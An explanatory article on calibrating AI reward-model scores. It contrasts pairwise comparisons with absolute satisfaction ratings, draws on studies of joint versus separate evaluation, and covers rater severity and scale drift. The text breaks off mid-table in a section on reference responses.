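# Absolute satisfaction ratings and pairwise comparisons as data for calibrating reward scores

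## Why a score learned from comparisons does not say whether users were satisfied

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive, developers of AI assistants use this score to train an assistant towards better answers, pick one of several drafts, or filter a large pile of text for further training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, put a layer on top that outputs a single number, and fit the result to human judgements of responses.

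Those judgements come in two main formats. In an absolute rating, a person scores one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes adding how much better it is. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. This works well for many purposes, but it leaves most reward scores without a fixed level, so nobody can tell from a score of 5 whether the user got what they wanted.

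### From comparisons to scores

The standard bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$ with reward scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

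$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To train the reward model, engineers collect many comparisons, write $y_w$ for the response the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, and adjust the network to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

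$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other response, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and a preferred response that scores 1 point lower adds 1.31.

Now take any reward model and add to its scores a number $c(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Call the new scores $r'$. For two responses to the same prompt,

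$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = \big[r(x,A) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B) + c(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The added number cancels in the difference between the two responses' scores. The loss depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have exactly the same loss on any set of same-prompt comparisons. They also have the same accuracy on any benchmark that asks which of two responses to one prompt people preferred. Collecting more comparisons of this sort does not help, because the added number cancels in those too. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats all reward functions that differ by such a term as one equivalence class and describes this ambiguity as well known.

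In chess the same ambiguity is nearly harmless. Hamilton and colleagues show that a player's strength is unique up to a multiplicative constant, which becomes an additive constant on the logarithmic scale that reward models use. One constant covers the whole pool of players, because games link them all, directly or through common opponents. Responses to different prompts normally never meet. Each prompt is a little tournament of its own, with its own free constant, and a dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 constants open. (Raters could compare responses across prompts, but most of the literature restricts comparisons to a single prompt, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.)

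A made-up example shows how comparisons can leave out whether users were satisfied. Raters compare two responses, A and B, to each of two prompts. In the first prompt, a user asks for five miles in kilometres. Both responses are right, and A also shows the working. In the second, a user asks when a particular shop's refund period ends. Both responses invent a date, though A at least suggests checking the receipt. For each prompt, 73% of raters prefer A.

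| Prompt and response | Reward score | Equally good alternative score | Do users accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, A | 5.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Miles, B | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Refund, A | 5.0 | −1.0 | No |
| Refund, B | 4.0 | −2.0 | No |

The alternative column subtracts 6 from both refund scores, so a cut-off at zero would separate the acceptable responses from the others. But the comparisons give no reason to choose that column over the first, or over a third that subtracts 6 from the miles scores instead. With the third column, the same cut-off would accept only the two unacceptable responses.

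Developers often fix the scores by convention. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions shifting all scores so that they average zero over the dataset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, adds a penalty on the square of $r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)$, the summed scores of the two responses in a pair. Without it, each reward model could settle on its own $c(x)$, and taking the median or minimum across models would be meaningless. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly includes a centring term to keep the scores of an ensemble's members from drifting apart. These conventions make reward models comparable with one another, but they don't show whether users were satisfied. The pairwise penalty makes matters worse in the example, because it pulls both prompts to scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the two good answers get the same scores as the two useless ones.

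### What the unit measures

Comparisons do fix one thing besides order, which is the size of the gaps. The unit comes from the randomness in people's choices. Sun and colleagues spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula: each response has a definite value, each annotator perceives that value with some personal error, and the difference between an annotator's errors on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. Suppose instead that the errors are larger or smaller by a factor $b$. The chance of preferring $A$ is then

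$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{b}\right),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the underlying values. The data reveal only the ratio, so the usual practice is to absorb $b$ into the scores. A reward score therefore measures value in multiples of the annotators' noise. If annotators never disagreed there would be no unit at all: the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

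The gap between two scores learned from comparisons is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other, which is an odd unit for measuring satisfaction. If two answers are correct but one has a glaring typo, 95% of raters might prefer the clean one, giving a gap of 2.9. If two pieces of code look equally good but only one runs, most raters might not test them, and 60% might prefer the one that works, giving a gap of 0.4. Users would be content with both answers in the first pair but only with the working code in the second. The typo produces the larger gap because it is easier to spot, even though it matters less to users.

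The standard model also assumes the same amount of noise for every prompt. If people agree more readily about arithmetic than about poems, a score gap of 1 represents a smaller difference in underlying value for arithmetic than for poetry. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one, as in the older Thurstone model, would not fix any of these problems. The noise sets the unit in both models, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits.

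### Ratings have a level, in the rater's own units

A reward model trained on absolute ratings does not have a free constant for each prompt. The usual loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating. If raters gave the two refund answers 2 and 1 out of 5, scores of 5 and 4 are each 3 points too high, so the loss is large even though the order is right. In general, the squared loss contains a term for the gap between a prompt's average score and its average rating, so training pulls $c(x)$ towards the level that the raters used (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*).

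Raters interpret the same satisfaction scale differently, a difference known as rater severity. One person uses a 3 to mean that the response did the job, while another uses it to mean that the response was disappointing. The steps between ratings may also be unequal. Moving from 2 to 3 may be the difference between a failed task and a finished one, while moving from 4 to 5 may reflect only added polish.

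Even ratings vary in how much information about level they contain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of variation in helpfulness ratings that lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 0.26 in HelpSteer, a public dataset from NVIDIA, and −0.01 in its successor, HelpSteer2, meaning they could detect none. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from, who the raters were and how they worked, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. A level taken from ratings is therefore specific to the people who gave them and the procedure they followed, and whether it matches users' satisfaction has to be tested separately.

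### Which uses need a level

To pick the best of several responses to one prompt, you only need to know their order, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley-Terry model isn't necessary for this purpose.

Reinforcement learning, where developers train an assistant to produce responses with high reward scores, needs nearly as little information from the scores. It usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving too far from the assistant's starting behaviour. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies the results for every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the best policy stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization*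 proves this as a lemma. The size of the gaps between scores does matter, since doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In practice, a badly placed score level can also make training noisy and unstable, but developers can deal with that by subtracting a baseline, without knowing what satisfies users.

A customer-service system might pass a question to a human agent when none of its drafts is good enough. To do this it needs a measure of absolute quality, and a ranking of the drafts doesn't provide one. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that choosing the best of $N$ drafts can return the least bad of many poor ones. In their experiments, the number of selected responses that fell short of the quality threshold more than doubled as $N$ went from 1 to 32. They propose giving raters an outside option, which lets them reject every response shown and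 supplies the zero point that comparisons alone lack.

A threshold on a raw score can also mean different things on different data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a HelpSteer panel. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Thresholds fitted to limit the share of poor responses among those kept transferred better. For four of the six models, that share changed by no more than five percentage points.

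Comparing responses across prompts also requires a level. Selecting the best 30% of a large pool of responses means deciding whether a response to one prompt beats a response to another, and $c(x)$ directly affects that decision. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra responses and subtracted their average score from the scores of the four rated ones. This preserved the order within each prompt but changed 23 to 50% of the selected responses, depending on the reward model, and lowered the selection's average human rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

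The ratings fell, which suggests that the raw levels were not pure noise, since subtracting most of that noise should have helped. Three of the six reward models had learned from pairwise comparisons alone, and one of those had the largest drop. A likely explanation is that a network applies what it learns on some prompts to others. After training on thousands of comparisons in which responses with invented facts lost, it tends to give such responses low scores on any prompt. The level would then have some relation to quality, even though the training loss does not determine it. On HelpSteer2, however, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the reward scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings, so a good part of the level there probably has little to do with how helpful raters found the responses.

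The same problem arises when tracking a product over time, because the mix of prompts changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length. All seventeen released reward models they examined gave the longer half a lower average score, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves showed no clear difference. The average score could therefore fall merely because users started writing longer prompts. Retraining the reward model on comparisons could also make the average jump with no change in the product, because the new version may have different values of $c(x)$.

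The last common use is adding up scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A plain sum still ranks the responses to one prompt correctly whatever the constants are, if the units are comparable (each unit depends on how much raters disagreed about that quality). But a very high score on one quality can offset a failure on the other. A developer who wants responses that are both helpful and harmless needs further increases in each score to count for little once the response is good enough on that quality, which again requires a threshold for "good enough". *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that summing suitably transformed scores works like a logical AND. Models trained this way had more balanced scores on the two qualities than models trained on the raw sum, and improved more over the starting model.

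### Two senses of "calibrated"

People who call a reward model well calibrated usually mean pairwise calibration. For example, among pairs where the score gap implies a 73% preference, raters prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. In a typical test, *WildReward* (2026) fits a curve from score gaps to confidence on half of its data, then measures on the other half how far confidence is from actual accuracy (expected calibration error). Its reward model learned from satisfaction labels in real conversations, but the test uses only the score gap between a chosen and a rejected response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the idea to four responses at a time, converting their scores into probabilities of being the best of the four, and finds that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate. In both tests $c(x)$ cancels, so a reward model could pass them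 perfectly whatever the levels of its scores.

A score is calibrated for satisfaction if it predicts how often users are satisfied with a single response. Neither satisfaction calibration nor pairwise calibration implies the other. If every response to a prompt received the same score, equal to the overall share of satisfied users for that prompt, the scores would be calibrated for satisfaction but useless for choosing between two responses. The scores in the miles and refund example have perfect pairwise calibration but provide no information about acceptance.

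*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer, a function that converts scores into probabilities, for uses such as routing queries and blocking unsafe output. Such a layer can use only the information in the score. In the example, one accepted response and one rejected response score 5.0, and another such pair scores 4.0, so the best function of the score alone returns 50% for every response. That figure is correct on average when the two kinds of prompt are equally common, but it doesn't help decide which responses to withhold. If refund questions grow to three quarters of the traffic, the true acceptance rate drops to 25%, while the scores and the predicted 50% don't change.

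## Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same judgement

If a person who rates one response 5 and another 4 would also pick the first in a direct comparison, ratings seem to be the better data for a reward model, because they show how satisfied the person was with each response as well as which one they preferred. If ratings and comparisons measure different judgements, a developer needs to know which is closer to a user's satisfaction. In one experiment ratings and comparisons disagreed about most pairs of responses, and in another they agreed almost perfectly. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how many responses the raters could see while they were rating.

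### Separate raters, one response at a time

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the experiment with the discouraging result. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, write short responses to instructions from public collections, and took 500 pairs, each made up of two responses to the same instruction. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the pairs, choosing response 1, response 2 or "equal". Thirteen other workers rated the 1,000 responses one by one from 1 to 7. Four workers judged each pair and each individual response. Guidelines asked both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement.

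To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into verdicts. The response with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings make a tie. They pooled three of the four annotators on each side and got these results, as percentages of all pairs:

| Verdict from ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
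| Response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Most of the disagreement involved ties, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of pairs. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those (27.3% of all pairs).

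Ties were likely because about 80% of the ratings were 5, 6 or 7, and a rater could not record a slight difference between two responses that both deserved a 6. Pooling may have created more ties. To check agreement among annotators, Bansal and colleagues built reference ratings by averaging three ratings and rounding to a whole number. If they pooled ratings the same way here, a response rated 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one rated 4, 5 and 5, although the first had a higher average.

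Even so, 66% is low. Coin flips would give 50%, and with only about 207 such pairs the uncertainty runs from roughly 59% to 72%. What matters is how often two groups would disagree if both answered the same question, and the paper contains a rough answer. When a fourth annotator compared the pairs, their verdict matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Scored by that rule, the agreement between ratings and comparisons comes to 63.1%. Switching format therefore did about as much damage as switching annotators within one format. (The two numbers aren't quite comparable. Verdicts pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably had some effect of its own. But 59.4% is far too high as an estimate of that effect.)

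Many of the pairs were also close calls. When both formats produced a winner, the two ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they didn't. A single annotator's rating differed from the pooled rating by an average of 1.08 points, which is not much less than the gaps the ratings were meant to measure.

Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, both rate and compare the responses in 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of the pairs. Both methods picked a winner in 23.2% of pairs, and they picked the same one in 62% of those (14.3% of all pairs). Differences between raters can't explain the disagreement, because one model gave all the answers with its randomness set to zero. The comparison prompt offered only two answers, so the researchers asked each comparison question twice, with the responses in swapped order, and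 recorded a tie if the model's preference flipped. In the 47% of pairs recorded as ties, therefore, the order of presentation decided the answer. In a smaller check, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

Later work with models as judges has found the same bunching of scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judge models scored single responses from 1 to 10, they gave nearly all the preferred responses high scores, often above 8, and the rejected ones only slightly lower scores. Ties were frequent, and repeated ratings of the same response varied. These results support the explanation based on ties, but they come from model judges, whose tendency to avoid low scores may not resemble that of people.

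### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the format affects which reward model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. The researchers counted how often the picked response beat one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

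When people compared responses side by side, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, the one chosen by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and the one chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated each response separately, and the higher rating counted as a win, the ratings-trained model did better, improving on the random response by 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

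The reversal among human judges is thin. A difference of 0.7 points means little when each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and it would be safer to say that a fairly large advantage under comparisons disappeared under ratings. The pattern is clearer in a repeat with smaller reward models and GPT-3.5 as the judge:

| GPT-3.5 judged by | Win rate, trained on ratings | Win rate, trained on comparisons |
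|---|---|---|
| Rating single responses | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Comparing pairs | 43.9% | 47.3% |

The pattern might have come from the different losses used to train the two reward models, so the researchers converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained on those with the usual comparison loss. The ratings-based reward model still did better than the comparison-based one when GPT-3.5 rated responses (46% against 42%) and worse when GPT-3.5 compared them (45% against 47.3%). GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model could have learned how GPT-3.5 tends to answer one kind of question, and the effect may be smaller when the judges are people.

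Testing only on comparisons can mislead a team that wants its score to predict satisfaction. If the team also trains on comparisons, it could see a sizable gain that would shrink if people saw one response at a time.

### The same raters, with both responses in view

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA data in which the two formats agree much better. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could also declare neither response valid, but they could not call a tie. The resulting preference, on a scale from −3 to 3, correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. In 93.4% of the strong preferences, the two ratings differed by 3 or 4 points.

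In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale can. That is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. It also fits a survey study they cite, Alwin and Krosnick (1985), which found that ratings and rankings gave similar overall preferences but captured different, complementary aspects of them.

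The size of the figure is hard to interpret, however, because of how the researchers pooled the verdicts. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. Suppose two responses are equal and every annotator, unable to declare a tie, tosses a coin between "1 is slightly better" and "2 is slightly better". With three annotators, all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to zero. With four, at least three agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the procedure always produces a preference. The 45.5% must therefore include some preferences that arose by chance. It probably includes real differences too, since Wang and colleagues got their best reward model by training on ratings and then on preferences.

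The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect agreement:

| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in view while rating | One | Two |
| Who rated and who compared | Different people | The same people |
| Ties in a comparison | Allowed | Only through averaging |
| Outlying judgements | Kept | Removed |
| Measure of agreement | Identical verdict out of three | Correlation between rating gap and strength of preference |

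Some of the contrast comes from the measure alone. A pair with a four-point gap raises a correlation a lot, but it counts no more than a near-tie when identical verdicts are tallied. Wang and colleagues also discarded the 10% of pairs where even the three closest verdicts were more than two points apart, which removed much of the noise that Bansal and colleagues left in.

The first two rows matter more for interpreting the numbers. An annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The ratings were not independent of the comparison either, because the annotator could see both responses while rating them. A correlation of 0.90 shows that people's choices follow from the ratings they give side by side, but not whether those ratings match the ones they would have given to each response alone.

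Bansal and colleagues report one small result on this point. They collected another set of ratings from 1 to 7, with both responses in view, and turned them into verdicts as before. These verdicts disagreed with the ones from single-response ratings for 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct comparisons had. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the disagreement can't come from the difference between giving a number and making a choice. It is unclear how much of the 58% is noise, because there is no figure for how often two rounds of single-response ratings disagree with each other, but the result suggests that a rating given side by side behaves like a comparison.

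This is only a guess, but the side-by-side procedure used to collect HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings might also help explain why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no variation between prompts in those ratings. If raters use the scale mainly to show which of two responses is better, the ratings contain less information about whether either was any good.

### What a second response does to a judgement

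Psychologists studied this problem with consumer goods and job applicants long before anyone trained a reward model. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) distinguished joint evaluation, where the same people judge options side by side, from separate evaluation, where different people judge one option each. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine being music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. There were two dictionaries, both from 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

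Students who saw both offered more for B. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B, though this difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1). The shift between the two conditions was highly significant. Everyone answered in dollars, so a change of scale can't explain the reversal.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. In an example with made-up prices, a student who sees only one dictionary assumes that it has an ordinary number of entries, and would pay $25 for A, which is clean, or $20 for B, which has a torn cover. A student who sees both notices that B has twice as many entries and adds $10 for them, which raises B to $30 while A stays at $25. The torn cover lowers the price by $5 in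 both cases, and the order reverses because the student now takes the number of entries into account.

A further study tested the explanation by measuring how hard each attribute was to judge. Students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a fictional language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students also rated how clear an idea they had of what the numbers meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, and averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that the experienced programmer got an average of $33,200 and the one with good grades $31,200 when students judged them side by side, but $26,800 and $32,700 when they were judged separately. Comparison raised the experienced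 programmer's salary by $6,400 and lowered the other's by $1,500, so it changed the levels as well as the order.

Readers can judge the tone, spelling and layout of an AI response without seeing another one. It is harder to notice that a summary leaves out an important point, or that code could have been much simpler, until another response includes the point or has the simpler code. If Hsee's account applies to AI responses, these less obvious attributes should carry more weight in comparisons than in single-response ratings. The size of the difference depends on the reader, since an accountant, for example, can spot a mistake about depreciation without a second answer.

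Hsee and colleagues also describe what people need to know to judge an attribute alone. People who know only that higher is better give roughly the same evaluation to every value. If they know only a neutral reference point, they sort values into good and bad and barely distinguish within each group. Someone told that applicants average 500 on an admissions test regards scores of 590 and 610 as both good, but someone told that the average is 600 regards 590 as bad and 610 as good. People who know the best and worst possible values can make finer distinctions. Raters who know what counts as an acceptable response but little else may therefore produce many ties, as Bansal and colleagues found. Ties make it harder to rank responses, but they matter much less for locating the zero point because the raters are still separating the acceptable responses from the rest.

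### Which view is closer to the user's

A user normally gets one response, so rating a single response puts the rater in a position more like the user's than comparing two does. If a better answer existed, the user usually never saw it, so it had no direct effect on whether they were satisfied with the one they got.

Absolute ratings are not purely separate evaluations. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones. A rater who has scored fifty responses compares the next one with those, while a user compares it with the assistant's earlier answers or with a rival product. The user also knows what they needed, which the rater has to guess from the prompt.

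A serious objection to relying on single-response ratings is that people looking at one thing can miss what matters. Hsee (1998) found that people judging dinnerware sets separately favoured a set of 24 intact pieces over one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it was better, and people recognised this when they saw the two sets side by side. Similarly, a rater who sees only one response could give high marks to a fluent answer containing an invented refund date. If the rater also saw a response with a different date, they would know that at least one of the two was wrong.

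Bansal and colleagues collected written explanations from some annotators, and their published examples include a case on each side of this question. In one, the instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, without giving away the answer. Three raters who saw only the second of two responses gave it 7, 6 and 7, and none complained. When three annotators compared the two responses, two preferred the first, one of them because the second mentioned answers. Seeing the responses side by side led that annotator to notice what they considered a fault, which the raters who saw the second response alone had passed over.

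The other case went the opposite way. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, with further rules about the two people in it. Neither response contained a blank. Lone raters gave the longer response 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it had broken, while the shorter one got 4, 4 and 5. Yet two of three annotators in the comparison chose the longer response, one because the shorter was "kind of boring in comparison". With both responses failing the task, two of the annotators seem to have stopped checking the rules and looked for some other difference. (The paper's abstract says that people reward density when rating and accuracy when comparing, which is the reverse of what happened here. A handful of examples can't settle it.)

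Comparisons are an unreliable way to find errors. They expose a mistake when the other response happens to get that point right, or at least says something different. If both responses invent the same refund date, the comparison makes the date look more trustworthy. Comparisons also introduce influences that a user with a single response never encounters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which is about models as judges, notes that a preference for the longer response, or for the one in a particular position, is more likely to appear in relative judgements. Preferences can also change depending on which responses are offered, or form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

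A developer can deal with missed errors more directly by giving raters who see only one response a way to check it. In their guidelines, Wang and colleagues tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure whether a response is correct. In Hsee's terms, this makes a hard-to-judge attribute easier to evaluate without a second response for comparison.

A rater who has looked up a shop's refund policy knows more than the user did when the answer appeared. A user who reads a confident, invented date will probably be satisfied until they get to the shop. A rating given without checking the answer is therefore closer to how the user feels on reading it, while a rating given after checking is closer to how they feel after acting on it. The developer has to choose between the two before writing the raters' instructions, because the same response can deserve a 5 when the user reads it and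 a 1 after they act on it.

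## Keeping raters' scales stable

A rating depends on both the response and the rater. A developer using ratings to set the level of a reward score has to separate these two effects, then check that raters keep using the scale the same way over time. Many of the methods for this come from educational testing, where a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on which examiner read the essay.

### A model of the rater

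The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, is one of the most common starting points. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models rating summaries from 1 to 5. Without that paper's extra term for the aspect of the summary, the model for response $i$ and rater $r$ is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \tau_c.$$

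Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the response, which nobody observes directly, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity (higher means stricter), and $\tau_c$ is the cut-point between ratings $c$ and $c+1$.

Suppose the four cut-points are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a response has a quality of 1. A rater with severity 0 gives it a 4 or 5 about 65% of the time, with an average rating of 3.75. A rater with severity 1 gives it a 4 or 5 29% of the time, with an average of 3.0. Counting ratings of 4 or higher as "satisfied" would therefore produce very different satisfaction rates for the same response.

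Cut-points can also differ between raters. Someone who almost never gives a 5 has a high last cut-point, even if they are no stricter than others lower down the scale. Scale drift is a change in a rater's severity or cut-points over time.

If you add 1 to every quality and 1 to every severity, the formula gives the same probabilities. So if January's and June's ratings have no responses or raters in common, you can't tell from them whether the responses improved or the raters became more lenient. Every correction for drift therefore has to assume that something stayed fixed. For example, having the same raters in both months helps only if their standards didn't change.

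### Why scales move

Some people avoid the ends of a scale, others use them freely, and some tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. These habits may be stable for each person, but a panel's average shifts when its members change.

Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' data. With the cut-points above and a severity of 0, an improvement in quality from 0 to 1 raises the average rating by 0.75 points. An improvement from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.18, because most ratings are already 5. As AI models get better, equal improvements in quality therefore produce smaller gains in the ratings, even if raters apply the scale as before.

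Judgements also depend on what the rater has just seen. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which people heard or saw one item at a time, such as one of a set of tones that differed in loudness, and had to identify it. People made many mistakes, even between neighbouring tones they could easily tell apart in a pair. They also judged each item to be closer to the previous one than it really was, and further from the ones before that. The second effect was smaller and faded as more items came in between.

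Contrast with recent items is therefore only one of the sequence effects. If the same thing happens with AI responses, a good answer straight after a bad one gets a rating that is slightly too low. Stewart and colleagues propose that these effects arise because people judge each item by its difference from the previous one and have no long-term memory of absolute levels. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents later experiments as evidence against that explanation, but the effects themselves are much better established. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater also found them when people sorted items into categories, so there is reason to expect them when a rater sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable.

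It is harder to guess how large these effects are for long pieces of text. In one experiment reviewed by Stewart and colleagues, the previous item pulled people's judgments towards it more strongly when the items were dim and brief, which suggests that responses that are hard to judge may be more prone to this effect. Giving every rater a different random order prevents any response from always following a weak one, but the effect still adds noise to the ratings.

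Tired raters may become less sensitive to quality without becoming stricter. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) multiply the right-hand side of the formula by a discrimination factor and let it change smoothly over a rating session. If this factor falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the rating of a response of quality 1 drops from 3.75 to 3.59, while that of a response of quality −1 rises from 2.25 to 2.41. The gap between them shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.2.

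Raters' expectations can also rise. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical facilities are poor, report some of the least. Similarly, a rater who has got used to better AI assistants might give a 3 to an answer they would once have given a 4. This seems likely given how fast assistants have improved, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from the health figures.

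The best-documented drift is in online marketplaces, where it goes the other way. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a site where employers hire and rate remote workers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings went from 33% to 85%. Better work could explain some of this, so the researchers trained a program on an early stretch of data to predict the stars from the employer's written comment, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose far less than the real ones, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase over six years to inflation. The published version (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) gives the share only as "much of" the increase, but reports rising averages in five marketplaces.

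A simpler check gives the same result. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The likely cause is that employers don't want to hurt workers, or don't want trouble from them. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still gave that worker at least 4 stars in public. The site later began showing future employers averages of the private ratings, batched to hide who had given which rating. The private ratings started to rise immediately, while the written comments barely changed. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, so employers give even fewer of them.

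Reluctance to hurt a worker's job prospects should be a weak cause of inflation in ratings of AI, because nobody loses work when a user gives an AI response one star. Developers can still check for inflation by collecting written reasons with the ratings and seeing whether a complaint such as "the code didn't run" comes with the same number of stars as it did a year ago.

### Descriptions, reference responses and overlap

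The easiest remedy is to describe each point on the scale. A 3 might mean that the user could finish the task after fixing something, and a 4 that they could finish it without changes. This assumes that raters interpret the descriptions in the same way and keep consulting them. King and colleagues conclude that labelled scales help but are often insufficient.

It is worth checking that raters understand the descriptions before they start. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists first took a short test on what each criterion meant, and many dropped out at that point. The researchers also removed suspicious answers, such as those from someone who gave identical ratings throughout and finished in under two minutes, when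 the average was fifteen.

To measure drift directly, a developer can keep a fixed set of reference responses and mix them, unmarked, into the raters' work every month. Suppose model A gets an average rating of 3.8 in January and its successor, model B, gets 3.9 in June:

| | January | June | Change |
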